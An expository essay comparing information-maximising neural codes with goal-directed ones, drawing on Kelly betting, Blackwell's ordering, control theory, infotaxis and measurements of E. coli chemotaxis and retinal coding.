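Infomax always has the most information about the source, followed by Hybrid and then Max-Likelihood. The ranking by food is different and changes with $x$. Infomax eats the most only when $x$ is above about 0.317, where the three possible sites are almost equally likely, so the creature loses hardly any food by going to a neighbouring site. When the source is easier to predict, Infomax keeps missing it by one site to stay certain of the source's location.

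Agarwala and colleagues found the same pattern for four ways in which food might thin out around the source, though they also found an exception. They argue that Infomax would only do worse in a more realistic model, because it already has perfect measurements, perfect knowledge of how the source behaves and free movement. This is a persuasive reply to the claim that the best behaviour must always gather the most information. But information is still useful in the model. When the source is most predictable, Hybrid does better than Max-Likelihood because it seeks information whenever it is unsure.

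The result bears on Brette's argument only indirectly, because the model does not compare one code with another. The strategies differ in where the creature goes to take its measurements, and the sensor encodes distance the same way in all of them.

### Codes for control and for estimation

*Optimal Neural Codes for Control and Estimation* (Susemihl, Opper and Meir, 2014) compares codes. In its model, a population of neurons encodes a randomly drifting quantity in spikes, which a controller uses to push the quantity back towards zero. The penalty for the whole system grows with the square of the quantity's distance from zero and the square of the controller's effort. Each neuron fires most when the quantity is near its preferred value, and the codes differ in how wide this tuning is. If the neurons' peak firing rate is fixed, narrower tuning makes each spike more precise but produces fewer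 spikes.

There is a good reason to expect the same code to be best for estimation and control. In this type of problem, the controller can do no better than to work out its best estimate of the quantity and act as if the estimate were correct. One would think that a better estimate must then mean better control. But the cost that uncertainty adds, when there is a single quantity to control, has the form

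$$\int_0^T k(t)\,\Sigma(t)\,dt,$$

where $\Sigma(t)$ is the expected squared error of the estimate at time $t$, and $k(t)$ is how much an error at that time costs. The weight $k(t)$ depends on the goal and on what the controller's actions can do, so it plays the part that $w(s)$ played for the levels. An error at the last moment, for example, costs little if there is no time left to act on the estimate.

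Susemihl and colleagues judged codes for estimation by their error after a long series of observations, and codes for control by the cost of a task with a fixed duration. They found that the best tuning width was different for each. In the cases they plotted, the controller started with a very uncertain estimate of the state, which favoured broader tuning because the neurons had to supply many observations before the task ended. They also calculated mutual information, which was highest for the same code that was best for estimation. A researcher who judged these neurons by how much information they carry about the state would therefore recommend a code that makes the controller perform worse than it could.

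Their second comparison used two quantities that behave alike but matter unequally. They held the population's total firing rate fixed, so the neurons could encode one quantity more precisely only by encoding the other less precisely. The best code for estimation gave both equal precision, while the best code for control gave more to the quantity whose errors mattered more. In one system, a pair of randomly disturbed oscillators, the control code barely encoded the other quantity.

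Susemihl and colleagues present these theoretical results for simple systems as a proof of concept. The first result depends on the trade-off between the number of spikes and their precision. In a comparison case with a single sensor whose only adjustable feature was its noise, as little noise as possible was best for both purposes.

### Redefining efficiency to include the goal

A defender of efficient coding might say that all these examples rely on too narrow a definition. Perhaps we should measure information about what matters to the organism, as Barack and Jaegle suggest, or weight errors by their importance to it.

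Koren and Panzeri (2026), in *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding*, point out that whether a code is optimal depends on the criterion, and they review reasons to count more than accuracy about the stimulus. Spikes use energy, and the neurons that receive them can use only some of the information they carry. Koren and Panzeri cite recordings from mice in which correlations between neurons reduced the information in the population, yet were stronger when the mice made correct choices. A possible explanation is that receiving neurons respond more strongly to spikes that arrive together, so more of the information reached later stages of processing even though the population carried less.

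Efficiency can be redefined to remove the mismatch for the one-bit swimmer, but applying the new definition requires knowing that the cell seeks the substance and that a turn loses it 0.5. Under this definition, the most efficient code carries the most information about whether a turn would gain the cell more than it loses. The code with its boundary at −0.5 scores 0.81 bits, compared with 0.31 for the code that was best under the old measure. The new measure still doesn't determine which side of the boundary should trigger the turn. For the fleeing cell, the best boundary under the same measure would be 0.5.

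Efficient coding with an energy limit, but without the goal, does not single out the code the cell needs. Suppose the sensor has enough energy to spike in only a quarter of steps. The most informative codes then spike in exactly a quarter of steps and carry 0.81 bits. One of them is the goal-directed code, which spikes when $s$ is below −0.5, but a sensor that spikes in the top quarter of inputs, or in any other quarter, carries just as much. And if the penalty for turning, $c$, fell to 0.25, the cell would need a sensor that spikes in 37.5 per cent of steps, although the energy available for spikes had not changed.

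A fixed energy allowance might be a fact about the part, but the models that Koren and Panzeri describe instead score a code by the error in its signal plus a penalty for the energy its spikes use. Whoever sets the penalty has to decide how much accuracy a unit of energy is worth. For an animal, this depends on what else it could do with the energy, so it is again a fact about the whole.

The wider definitions are no worse as science, and they should predict real neurons better wherever the animal's needs have influenced its code. But they remove the mismatch by giving up the standard that applied to the part alone, which is the one Brette criticised. A defender can still say that the sensor's function is to encode, if "encode" now means supplying the information the rest of the organism needs.

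## When the two codes coincide

Under some conditions the two codes are the same, so an engineer could give a part its most informative code without knowing the goal of the whole, and the whole would lose nothing. Statisticians, gamblers and control engineers have all had reasons to look for these conditions, which are narrower than they first appear.

### Signals that are better for every goal

Signal 2 is a *garbling* of signal 1 if someone who received signal 1 could produce signal 2 by adding noise, without observing the world again. A blurred photocopy, for example, is a garbling of the original page. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell proved that signal 1 is at least as useful as signal 2 for every goal if, and only if, signal 2 is a garbling of signal 1.

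If signal 2 is a garbling of signal 1, meaning signal 1 with noise added, then signal 1 is at least as good for every goal, because anyone who has it can add the noise and then do whatever they would have done with signal 2. It is harder to show that if signal 2 is not a garbling of signal 1, then signal 2 is better for some goal. Adding noise never adds information, so a signal that is at least as good for every goal must carry at least as many bits, but a signal with more bits need not be better for every goal.

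*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that works well for a swimming cell. Suppose the water can be in one of three states, and the cell could have either of two sensors.

| State of the water | How common it is | Sensor A spikes | Sensor B spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No food nearby | 3/8 | one time in three | never |
| Food ahead | 3/8 | one time in three | two times in three |
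| Food behind | 1/4 | always | always |

Sensor A carries 0.31 bits about the state and sensor B carries 0.66. The cell gains 1 if it swims on when food is ahead or turns when food is behind, and nothing otherwise. If it turns at every spike, it gains 1/2 on average with sensor A but only 3/8 with sensor B. It would also gain 3/8 on average if it had no sensor and never turned, so sensor B's extra bits don't help with this goal.

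Now suppose the cell has to judge whether there is any food nearby, perhaps so it can rest when there is none. With sensor B it can be right seven times in eight. With sensor A it can be right five times in eight, which is no better than always assuming there is food. Each sensor is useless for the goal the other serves, and neither is a garbling of the other.

An engineer who doesn't know the goal can therefore be sure of choosing the best code for a part only if all the other permitted codes are garblings of one permitted code. Such a code exists if only the amount of noise can be adjusted, which explains why Susemihl and colleagues found that the least noisy sensor was best for both estimation and control. The one-bit swimmer has no such code, because no amount of noise turns one threshold into another.

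If we know how often two real sensors respond in each state, a computer can easily check whether one is a garbling of the other. But Blackwell's theorem also assumes that the rest of the system uses whichever signal it gets as well as possible. His ordering therefore ranks the reversed *Paramecium* membrane as equal to the normal one, even though the cilia respond to a spike by turning the cell in both cases.

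The condition is easier to meet if the goals are all of one kind. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) describes Lehmann's ordering, which applies to problems where states and actions both run from low to high and higher actions work better in higher states. For example, a muscle has to pull harder against heavier weights. Lehmann's ordering ranks more pairs of signals than Blackwell's, but it still leaves some unranked.

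### A gambler for whom bits are money

The two codes also coincide when each bit of information contributes equally to the goal. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, found such a goal in gambling.

Suppose two equally good horses race every week, and the track pays $2 for each $1 bet on the winner. Before each race, a gambler gets a tip over a private wire. The tip is right nine times in ten, so the wire carries 0.53 bits per race. If he stakes all his money on the tipped horse in every race, his expected wealth after ten races is 357 times what he began with, but he has a 65 per cent chance of ending with nothing, because one wrong tip loses him everything.

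Kelly's gambler wants his money to grow as fast as possible over the long run. He puts 90 per cent of it on the tipped horse and 10 per cent on the other, so a right tip multiplies his money by 1.8 and a wrong one by 0.2. After ten races with nine right tips he has about 40 times as much as he began with. His growth rate, in doublings per race, is

$$G=0.9\log_2 1.8+0.1\log_2 0.2=0.53.$$

This equals the number of bits per race. Without the wire he could not expect his money to grow, so the growth the wire adds equals its mutual information.

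The same holds for any number of horses, and for unfair odds, provided the track keeps no share of the bets. The best gambler ignores the odds and divides his money according to how likely each horse is to win. Better odds make him richer, but equally so with or without the wire. An engineer who knew nothing about the odds could therefore build him the best possible wire by maximising its information about the winner. If the wire's input is the winner, its efficient code is also its goal-directed code.

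Kelly pointed out that this result has limits. If the gambler's wife allowed him a dollar a week and he couldn't reinvest his winnings, he should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. A tip that never changed that choice would be worthless, however many bits it carried. The simple result also fails if the track takes a cut. Kelly noted that engineers had designed detectors for systems such as radar by maximising the information they transmit, and commented that "without further analysis such a procedure is unjustified". Brette made a similar point about neurons six decades later.

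### Organisms that hedge their bets

Natural selection resembles Kelly's gambling in that gains are reinvested automatically, because offspring have offspring of their own. In *The fitness value of information*, Bergstrom and Lachmann imagine organisms that live for one year and must develop into one of two forms before they know what the year will be like. Suppose one form suits wet years, the other suits dry years, and an organism with the wrong form dies.

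If a lineage always takes the form suited to the more common kind of year, the first year of the other kind wipes it out. Selection therefore favours lineages that hedge, so that the share of members in each form matches how often the kind of year it suits occurs. If the organisms can detect a cue about the coming year, the cue raises their lineage's growth rate by exactly the mutual information between the cue and the year, regardless of how many offspring a successful organism has.

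This changes when mistakes are less deadly. The table gives the value of a cue in doublings per generation, calculated with Bergstrom and Lachmann's formulas, assuming wet and dry years are equally common.

| How often the cue is right | Information in the cue | Worth if the wrong form dies | Worth if the wrong form has half as many offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.03 bits | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 0.53 | 0.32 |
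| 100% | 1 bit | 1 | 0.42 |

In the last column, the cue is worth its full information only in the first row. There the organisms do best by hedging both before and after they get the cue. With a more reliable cue they all take the same form, and each further bit of information gains them less than one bit.

A cue can carry information but be worth nothing. Suppose that four years in five are wet and that the wrong form still has half as many offspring as the right one. Without a cue, all the organisms should take the wet form. A cue that leaves the chance of a wet year at either 70 or 90 per cent carries 0.05 bits but changes nothing, because the wet form is the best choice in both cases. A different cue might indicate, one year in twenty, that a dry year is as likely as a wet one. It would carry only 0.02 bits, but the lineage would gain by hedging in those years. The lineage would therefore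 do better with a sensor for the second cue than with one for the first, even though the first carries more information.

Bergstrom and Lachmann also prove that a cue cannot be worth more than the information it carries, whatever the payoffs. For example, a cue might identify which of four equally likely kinds of year is coming. Organisms without the cue can split equally among the four responses, so that a quarter of them respond correctly in any year. They then fall behind organisms with the cue by at most a factor of four per generation, or 2 bits, which is the information the cue carries.

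This ceiling depends on all the organisms getting the same cue. Rivoire and Leibler (2010), in *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments*, list three assumptions behind the exact equality: individuals have no memory, they all perceive the same signal, and only those perfectly suited to the environment survive. When individuals have their own noisy sensors, information can be worth more than the mutual information. Suppose again that the two kinds of year are equally common and the wrong form dies, but that each organism's sensor is right nine times in ten, independently of the others. Then 90 per cent of the population survives each year, compared with half if it hedged without sensors. The sensors are worth $\log_2(0.9/0.5)=0.85$ doublings per generation, although each carries only 0.53 bits. If all the organisms shared one equally reliable cue, they would all be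 misled in the same years and would have to hedge against that.

Biologists could test whether a real population meets these conditions. *The Physics of Life* (2025) suggests using chemostats, vessels with a steady flow of nutrients, where growth rates are easy to measure. An experimenter could vary the surroundings and the cue, then compare the gain in growth with the information in the cue.

### Estimating first and acting afterwards

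Control engineers have a theorem that lets them design one part of a system without knowing its goal. It covers systems whose state $X$ changes from one step to the next by

$$X_{t+1}=AX_t+BU_t+V_t,$$

where $U$ is the controller's action, $V$ is a random disturbance, and $A$ and $B$ are fixed. A sensor measures the state with some noise. The cost at each step is $X^{\mathsf T}QX+U^{\mathsf T}RU$, so $Q$ says how bad it is to be away from the target of zero and $R$ how expensive it is to act.

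If the disturbances and the sensor's noise follow bell curves, a Kalman filter gives the best estimate of the state. It predicts the next state and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The controller then acts as if the estimate were exact, as in Susemihl and colleagues' model. The filter's settings depend on $A$, the sensor, and the sizes of the disturbances and noise, but not on $Q$ or $R$. An engineer can therefore build the best filter without knowing what the controller is for, a result called the separation principle.

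It applies to the filter once someone has chosen the sensor. If the sensor can send only so much information, the goal matters again. In *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016), Kostina and Hassibi show that an error in the estimate $\hat X$ adds an average cost of

$$\mathbb E\left[(X-\hat X)^{\mathsf T}A^{\mathsf T}MA\,(X-\hat X)\right],\qquad M=SB\,(R+B^{\mathsf T}SB)^{-1}B^{\mathsf T}S.$$

$S$ measures the future penalty for being away from the target, and it depends on both $Q$ and $R$. For a single quantity that the controller can adjust without penalty, the weight on a squared error is $a^2q$, so errors matter more if the quantity tends to grow by itself or if being off target is heavily penalized. If the controller's actions have no effect on a quantity, the weight is zero, and measuring that quantity for its own sake is pointless.

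Suppose a sensor has 4 bits to divide between two independent quantities that follow bell curves of equal width, and an error in the first does 16 times as much harm as an equal error in the second. Each bit spent on a quantity can at best divide its average squared error by four. Spending two bits on each gives the smallest total error, but spending three on the first and one on the second cuts the harm by more than half. With only 2 bits, the sensor should spend both on the first quantity. The total information is the same however the sensor divides its bits, so mutual information alone cannot determine which division is best.

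Tanaka, Mohajerin Esfahani and Mitter (2015), in *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information*, developed a method for finding the sensor that passes on the least information needed to keep the cost below a set limit. They tried it on a randomly generated system with four state variables. With a cost limit of 33, the best sensor reported three combinations of the variables and used 6.1 bits per step. With a limit of 40 it reported two combinations and used 3.3 bits, and with a limit of 80 it reported one and used 1.6. The more error the goal tolerated, the more of the state the sensor could ignore. (As *Rate-Cost Tradeoffs in Nonlinear Control* (2026) explains, such figures are lower bounds on what a real communication link would need, and nobody knows whether any link can reach them exactly.)

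Separation also depends on what information each part has. Kostina and Hassibi assume that the encoder and the controller both have access to past actions. In Hans Witsenhausen's 1968 counterexample, two controllers lack such shared information. The first measures a quantity exactly but is penalized for moving it. The second can move it without penalty but measures it only through noise, and has no access to the first controller's measurement or action. The aim is to bring the quantity close to zero while keeping the first controller's penalty small. The system is linear, the penalties are quadratic and the noise follows a bell curve, so one would expect proportional responses to be best.

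The best rules here are not proportional. Suppose the quantity starts with a typical size of 5, the noise in the second controller's view has a typical size of 1, and the first controller's move carries a penalty of 0.04 times its square. The best proportional rule for the first controller gives an average total penalty of 0.96. But if the first controller moves the quantity to +5 or −5, whichever is closer, the second can almost always tell which it is and cancel it exactly, and the average total penalty falls to 0.40. The first controller's action also works as a signal, and how well it works depends on the noise in the second controller's view, so nobody could find the best rule for the first controller by studying it alone.

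A swimming cell's turns also affect what its membrane senses next, so an action can be valuable partly for what the cell learns from it.

### Searching by following the information

*Infotaxis* is a search rule that relies on this. Vergassola and colleagues proposed it for finding the source of a smell in turbulent air, which breaks the smell into scattered patches and leaves no smooth gradient to climb. The searcher keeps a probability for every place where the source might be, updates these probabilities as it detects or fails to detect the smell, and takes the step it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. Vergassola and colleagues reasoned that cues are more frequent near the source, so a searcher that goes where it learns fastest should end up there.

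The quickest way to learn where something is need not be the quickest way to reach it. Suppose the source is one step to the left with probability 0.9 or one step to the right with probability 0.1, and there are no whiffs. A step in either direction reveals where the source is, so the two steps are equally good under infotaxis. But the searcher takes 1.2 steps on average to reach the source if it tries left first, and 2.8 if it tries right first.

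In *Searching for a source without gradients*, Loisy and Eloy (2021) tested infotaxis on grids of one to four dimensions. It almost always found the source, very long searches were rare, and the average search time grew as they expected it to for the best possible strategy. Infotaxis was much worse than the best possible strategy in one dimension, but their results suggest that the gap narrows as the number of dimensions increases.

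They found three ways to beat infotaxis. The first was to plan several steps ahead for information instead of one. The second, "space-aware infotaxis", also took account of distance. The third was to train a neural network by trial and error to reach the source quickly, and they consider the resulting strategies optimal or nearly so. They could not compare these strategies with an exact optimum, because even on a 10 by 10 grid, a 100-step search could lead to more different states of belief than there are atoms in the observable universe.

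Infotaxis does well because, in this environment, information and closeness to the source usually go together. In Agarwala and colleagues' foraging model, they often did not. A researcher has to compare an information maximiser with a searcher trained on the goal itself to find out whether it will do well in a new environment.

### Systems with many goals

A sensor that is ideal for one goal may be poor for the next, which suggests that a system whose goals keep changing needs sensors that are good at reporting the world in general. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) use evolutionary simulations to make this argument about perception in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*. They are replying to earlier simulations in which, under certain assumptions, selection favoured perception that shows an animal only how useful things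 are to it.

Usefulness depends on the goal. A pond is useful to a thirsty animal but an obstacle to one that is running away. If perception recorded only how good the pond was to drink from, the fleeing animal would lack the information it needed. An animal whose perception changed with its goals could cope, but fixed perception has to represent the pond more or less as it is.

The argument needs both flexible goals and inflexible perception, and it also depends on how much each goal counts. If the cell choosing between sensors A and B had to steer as often as it had to judge whether food was nearby, it would gain an average of 0.56 per task with sensor A and 0.63 with sensor B, so the more informative sensor would now be better. But if steering counted for more than twice as much as judging, sensor A would be better, even though the cell still had two goals.

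Even when the argument succeeds, it supports an *accurate* code, which is not necessarily efficient. A system that might need any part of the input range for a future goal has reason to assign more levels to rare inputs, as the nine-level sensor did to reduce its average error.

Two theorems about artificial agents lead to a similar conclusion about the whole system. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent stays within a fixed distance of the best possible performance across a large enough set of changes to its environment, such as changes in how common certain conditions are, it must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. If the agent performs as well as possible, the model is exact. They prove this by recovering the model from the agent's choices.

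*General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens and colleagues, argues that agents that can achieve many different goals, including ones that take many steps, contain a model of their environment. Suppose, for example, that an agent will pull a lever 100 times, and must first choose whether to aim for food at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. If a competent agent switches from the second goal to the first when $r$ reaches about 30, it must in some sense have the information that the lever gives food about 30 per cent of the time. Someone who gave the agent enough such choices could reconstruct how the environment works. An agent that looks only one step ahead need not have this information, even if it acts perfectly by that standard. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the claim to agents that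 see only part of their surroundings.

These theorems describe what an outsider could recover from an agent's behaviour. Since a network's activations produce its behaviour, Richens and colleagues conclude that the activations must encode the model. But this doesn't show that the model is in any one part, or that each part carries as much information as it can. A sensor could discard everything that makes no difference to any of the agent's goals, and the agent would still satisfy the theorem. The theorem also holds if no one trained the network to predict its surroundings.

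To find out whether the many-goals argument applies to a particular system, a researcher would first need to know which goals the system pursues and how much each matters. *Paramecium* has few goals. It has to find food and avoid obstacles and harmful chemicals, so there may be much about the water that it never needs to detect. The researcher could then change the goal while keeping the inputs the same, and see whether the sensor's code changes. If it does, perception is not fixed and need not serve every goal at once. Brette's evidence from the visual cortex suggests that at least some perception is flexible in this way. If the code stays the same, the researcher could coarsen the signal where the present goal doesn't use fine distinctions, and then switch to other goals. If the argument applies, performance should be unaffected at first and fall after some of the switches.

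## Which code bacteria and animals are found to use

The response of *E. coli* to a brief pulse of attractant is simple enough to compare with the predictions of different objectives. According to *Chemotaxis when Bacteria Remember*, a graph of the response has a positive lobe, when the cell is more likely than usual to run, followed by a longer, shallower negative lobe of about the same area.

The signal changes only the probability that a motor switches direction. *Chemotactic Responses of Tethered Bacteria*, a Caltech thesis, reports that when the concentration around fixed cells changed gradually, the times a motor turned one way before switching still followed an exponential distribution, as they would if the motor switched at random with a probability set by the signal.

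Let $K(u)$ be how much the concentration $u$ seconds ago lengthens the current run. In *E. coli*, $K$ is positive for roughly the past second and negative for the three seconds before that.

### Climbing fast and staying at the top

Clark and Grant (2005), in *The bacterial chemotactic response reflects a compromise between transient and steady-state behavior*, judged possible responses by two criteria. Over short times cells should move up the gradient, and over long times they should gather where the concentration is highest. A response that does best on one criterion does badly on the other.

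A short calculation for weak gradients shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose that runs last $\tau$ seconds on average and that every tumble gives the cell a random heading. Then, up to constant factors,

$$\text{climbing}=\int_0^\infty K(u)\,e^{-u/\tau}\,du,\qquad \text{gathering}=-\int_0^\infty K(u)\left(1-e^{-u/\tau}\right)du.$$

"Climbing" is the average speed at which cells released at one point move up the gradient. "Gathering" is how strongly cells crowd into rich water after a long time. The factor $e^{-u/\tau}$ is the chance that a cell has not tumbled for $u$ seconds, so climbing depends mostly on concentrations from the present run, but older concentrations matter for gathering. A cell that has just left a rich patch met a high concentration a few seconds ago. A negative $K$ for that time shortens its run, so it soon turns and may go back into the patch, while a positive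 $K$ sends it further away.

In the table, $\tau$ is one second and each lobe has an area of 1. The positive lobe covers the past second, and the negative lobe covers the three seconds before that.

| Response | Climbing | Gathering |
|---|---|---|
| Positive lobe only | 0.63 | −0.37 |
| Negative lobe only | −0.12 | 0.88 |
| Both lobes | 0.52 | 0.52 |

A cell with only the positive lobe climbs fastest, but in the long run such cells are rarest where food is most plentiful. A cell with only the negative lobe is best at gathering where food is plentiful, but at first it drifts slightly the wrong way. A cell with both lobes has most of the climbing speed and a good part of the ability to gather. When Clark and Grant combined their two criteria into one, the best response closely resembled the measured response.

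Celani and Vergassola (2010), in *Bacterial strategies for chemotaxis response*, also derived the observed response, but from a different objective. They asked which response guarantees a cell the largest minimum uptake of attractant, however the attractant is spread over space and time. They concluded that adaptation evolved to cope with a fluctuating environment, not to widen the range of concentrations the cell can sense. The table suggests why a worst-case criterion would favour both lobes. A cell with only the positive lobe does worse in a lasting patch of food than a cell that ignores food, and a cell with only the negative lobe may never reach a patch that soon disappears.

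### Filtering out noise

The third objective is to estimate as accurately as possible how fast the concentration is changing. Attractant molecules reach the cell at random moments, so a cell that counted them would have to average over some stretch of the past. If the stretch were too short, chance arrivals would swamp the signal, and if it were too long, much of it would date from before the last tumble. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, model such an ideal counter. If it lengthens its runs in proportion to its best estimate, their model leads to

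$$K(u)\propto a\,e^{-au/\tau}-b\,e^{-bu/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is now the time for which a heading typically persists, about 1.2 seconds. The numbers $a$ and $b$ are the positive solutions of $p^4-p^2+\gamma=0$, and $\gamma$ is the signal-to-noise ratio of the arriving molecules. (This form holds while $\gamma$ is below a quarter.) In a gradient where the concentration changes by about 5 per cent per millimetre, around a background of 1 micromolar, $\gamma$ is 0.15. The ideal response is then positive for 1.9 seconds and negative afterwards, and its total area is zero.

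Compromising between climbing and gathering, guarding against the worst case, and removing noise all lead to a response with a positive lobe followed by a negative one. A biologist who started from any of these explanations could report that *E. coli* behaves optimally, but the general shape of the response would not show which one was right.

An ideal counter needs a longer memory when attractant is scarce. If the signal is weak, the negative lobe of its response should last about three times as long with a tenth of the attractant. Mattingly and colleagues measured adaptation in attractant backgrounds of 0.1, 1 and 10 micromolar and found that its duration depended only weakly on the background. The cells therefore do not adjust their memory as an ideal counter would, although one fixed setting might still suit the waters where they evolved.

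### How much information a climbing cell uses

In their 2021 study, Mattingly and colleagues asked how fast a cell could climb with the information it has. They compared every way in which a cell's tumbling could depend on past concentrations and found that its drift speed $v_d$ cannot exceed

$$v_0\,F\sqrt{\frac{\ln 2\;\dot I}{12\,D_r}},$$

where $v_0$ is its swimming speed, $\dot I$ is the information in bits per second that passes from the signal to its behaviour, and $D_r$ measures how quickly random buffeting turns it off course. $F$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how often the cell tumbles and how far each tumble turns it. For a typical cell it was 0.53.

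Because speed grows with the square root of information, even a small amount of information is surprisingly useful. Suppose a cell on a line decides once a second which way to swim and gets it right 52 times in 100. Its signal carries about 0.001 bits per decision, and the cell advances at 4 per cent of its swimming speed. Doubling that speed takes 54 correct decisions in 100 and four times as much information. According to the bound, a hundredth of a bit per second is enough for *E. coli* to climb a gradient at about 6 per cent of its running speed.

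To find the actual information rate, Mattingly and colleagues measured the signals a swimming cell meets, CheA's response to them and the noise in CheA's activity. They tracked swimming cells to find the signals, because in a still gradient the concentration around a cell changes only as the cell moves. To measure the response, they fixed cells to glass and switched the attractant concentration up and down by 10 per cent, ten times each way. They had attached a fluorescent protein to CheY and another to CheZ. When CheY and CheZ bind, one fluorescent protein passes energy to the other, so the colour of the light showed how active CheA was. To measure the noise, they recorded this light from 262 cells at a constant concentration.

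They then measured drift speed in a millimetre-wide channel, across which the concentration rose by 10 to 49 per cent. In the shallowest gradient, their formulas give an information rate of 0.0022 bits per second, or one bit every seven and a half minutes, and the cells climbed at about 2 per cent of their swimming speed. In the steepest gradient, the cells got sixteen times as much information and climbed four times as fast.

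In the preprint, the cells reached 66 per cent of the highest speed that their information allowed. The published article gives a more cautious estimate, that they came within a factor of two of it. By either estimate, a typical cell could not climb much more than twice as fast without more information. This is what Mattingly and colleagues mean by calling chemotaxis information-limited.

The published article also reports that some of the information in CheA's activity is irrelevant to climbing. The useful information is how fast the concentration is changing now. But CheA takes several seconds to adapt, and a cell keeps a heading for little more than one second, so CheA's activity also reflects earlier headings. Counting all the bits in the signal would therefore overestimate how useful it is for climbing. In *E. coli*, then, measurements show that a part's signal contains information that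 the whole cell cannot use for this goal.

### Why the cell does not have more information

The 2021 study left open whether cells could get more information. In 1977 Howard Berg and Edward Purcell calculated how accurately a cell could measure a concentration if it counted every molecule that reached it, and argued that bacteria come close to this limit. Mattingly and colleagues compared cells' accuracy with this limit directly in a paper first posted in 2024 and published in *Nature Physics* in 2026 as *E. coli chemosensing accuracy is not limited by stochastic molecule arrivals*.

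One study compared *E. coli* with an ideal cell that registers every molecule landing on a circular patch the size of the receptor cluster. The molecules were aspartate, an attractant to which the cells are especially sensitive. At 1 micromolar, about 120,000 of them arrive per second. The study calculated how much information these arrivals contain about the current rate of change in concentration, and how much of that information CheA's activity preserves.

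In shallow gradients, CheA's activity contained at most 1.4 per cent of the information in the arriving molecules. The share rose to about 10 per cent in the steepest gradient, but not because the cells counted better there. When the signal is that strong, even a poor sensor can follow it fairly well, and a perfect one has little left to gain. Most of the loss came from slow fluctuations in CheA's own activity, which were much larger than the fluctuations that chance arrivals would cause. Cells with the same genes differ, but even at the 95th percentile they seemed to be only about five times closer to the limit. (That estimate assumes that a cell's swimming, response and noise vary independently, since the experiments could not measure all three in one cell.)

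This is compatible with the 2021 result because the two studies compare different quantities. The 2021 study measured how much of its possible speed a cell achieves given the information in CheA's activity. The later study measured how much of the information outside the cell reaches CheA. A cell can lose 98.6 per cent of the information at its surface and still use the rest well. By the square-root law, it would then climb the gradient at about 12 per cent of the speed of an ideal cell that swims in the same way. Simulated cells followed this law closely.

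According to Mattingly and colleagues, Berg and Purcell went wrong by assuming that a cell must determine in each run whether it is heading up the gradient. That would require a signal-to-noise ratio above $16/3$. Simulated cells climbed the gradient with a ratio of 0.15, because many decisions that are only slightly better than random add up.

Such a large loss doesn't necessarily make the receptor cluster's code inefficient, because a code can be efficient within limits that include unavoidable noise. Mattingly and colleagues suggest several possible causes of the loss. The cluster has to work over a wide range of concentrations and detect many substances with different receptors, which weakens its response to any one of them. It also has to amplify faint signals enough for the motors to respond despite their own noise, and the dense packing that allows this may add noise. A better sensor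 might use more energy than the extra food would provide, or selection may have favoured other abilities, such as staying at a concentration peak.

A cell that needed to count as many molecules as possible would do best to spread its receptors evenly over its surface, but *E. coli* gathers them into a cluster. Clustering makes more sense for a sensor that has to drive noisy motors, so the best design for the sensor again seems to depend on what comes after it. Mattingly and colleagues propose measuring information rates in single cells or in mutants. If any of these cells came close to the physical limit, ordinary cells would have to be losing information because of resource demands or competing goals, not because of a barrier that no such cell can overcome.

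In *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, a commentary on this work, Endres (2026) finds it compelling but suggests that cells may not need more information. He cites Berg and Purcell's result that receptors covering 1 per cent of the surface are enough to come fairly close to the physical limit, and Celani and Vergassola's worst-case strategy. He adds that noise can produce irregular, occasionally very long runs, which might help cells explore patchy surroundings. He would also like simulations with more of the biochemistry, because the conclusions rest mainly on information theory.

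Some of Endres's evidence is in dispute. He cites a model that Brumley and colleagues fitted to experimental data, in which drift varied by only a few per cent over a wide range of noise levels. The same study had placed the marine bacterium *Vibrio ordalii* within a factor of six of the physical limit. Mattingly and colleagues think the study put that limit too low by a factor of about 90, because it assumed that cells treat each tenth of a second separately instead of averaging over a whole run. Extra information would help a cell that had to climb a shallow gradient. Whether wild *E. coli* has enough information depends on how often it has to climb such gradients and how much it gains when it does, which nobody has yet measured.

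### Efficient codes in the eye

The evidence for efficient coding is stronger in animal eyes. A classic example is Simon Laughlin's 1981 work on cells in the fly's eye, whose responses match the statistics of natural contrast. A cell's response changes most steeply over the contrasts that are most common, so it uses all its levels of response about equally often. If a contrast $s$ occurs with probability density $p(s)$ and responses run from 0 to 1, such a cell responds with

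$$R(s)=\int_{-\infty}^{s}p(s')\,ds'.$$

The match distinguishes between at least two objectives, because a cell that had to keep its average squared error small would follow the cube-root rule instead. If contrasts were distributed along a bell curve, that cell's response would rise over a wider range.

The vertebrate retina has a more obvious need to economise, because it has about 100 million light-sensitive cells but only about a million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Virgili and Marre (2025), in *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, review attempts to explain how ganglion cells respond as the best way to compress the image. Many ganglion cells respond to light in the centre of a small region and respond less if the area around it is also lit. Neighbouring points in a natural scene tend to be about equally bright, so this arrangement avoids sending nearly the same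 information twice. In dim light, noise is a bigger problem and some of that repetition is useful, so efficient coding correctly predicts that surrounding light will reduce the response less.

Theorists can explain more by adding the requirement that cells send as few spikes as possible. This explains why cells divide into ON cells, which respond to brightening, and OFF cells, which respond to darkening, and why OFF cells are often smaller and more numerous. It also explains why the centres of the regions that ON and OFF cells cover lie further apart than they would by chance. These are good results, given that the theory takes no account of what the animal does with its eyes.

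Efficient coding theory has not explained why there are so many kinds of ganglion cell. Mice have at least 32, and the theory accounts for only a few of the divisions between them. Virgili and Marre think this is partly because most efficient coding models assume nearly linear cells, and different kinds of cell can look alike in a linear model even though they respond differently to natural scenes. More realistic models have many more adjustable features, so a single objective can have several best solutions, and the animal may use none of them. They recommend studying the retina one visual task at a time and finding out which cells contribute to each.

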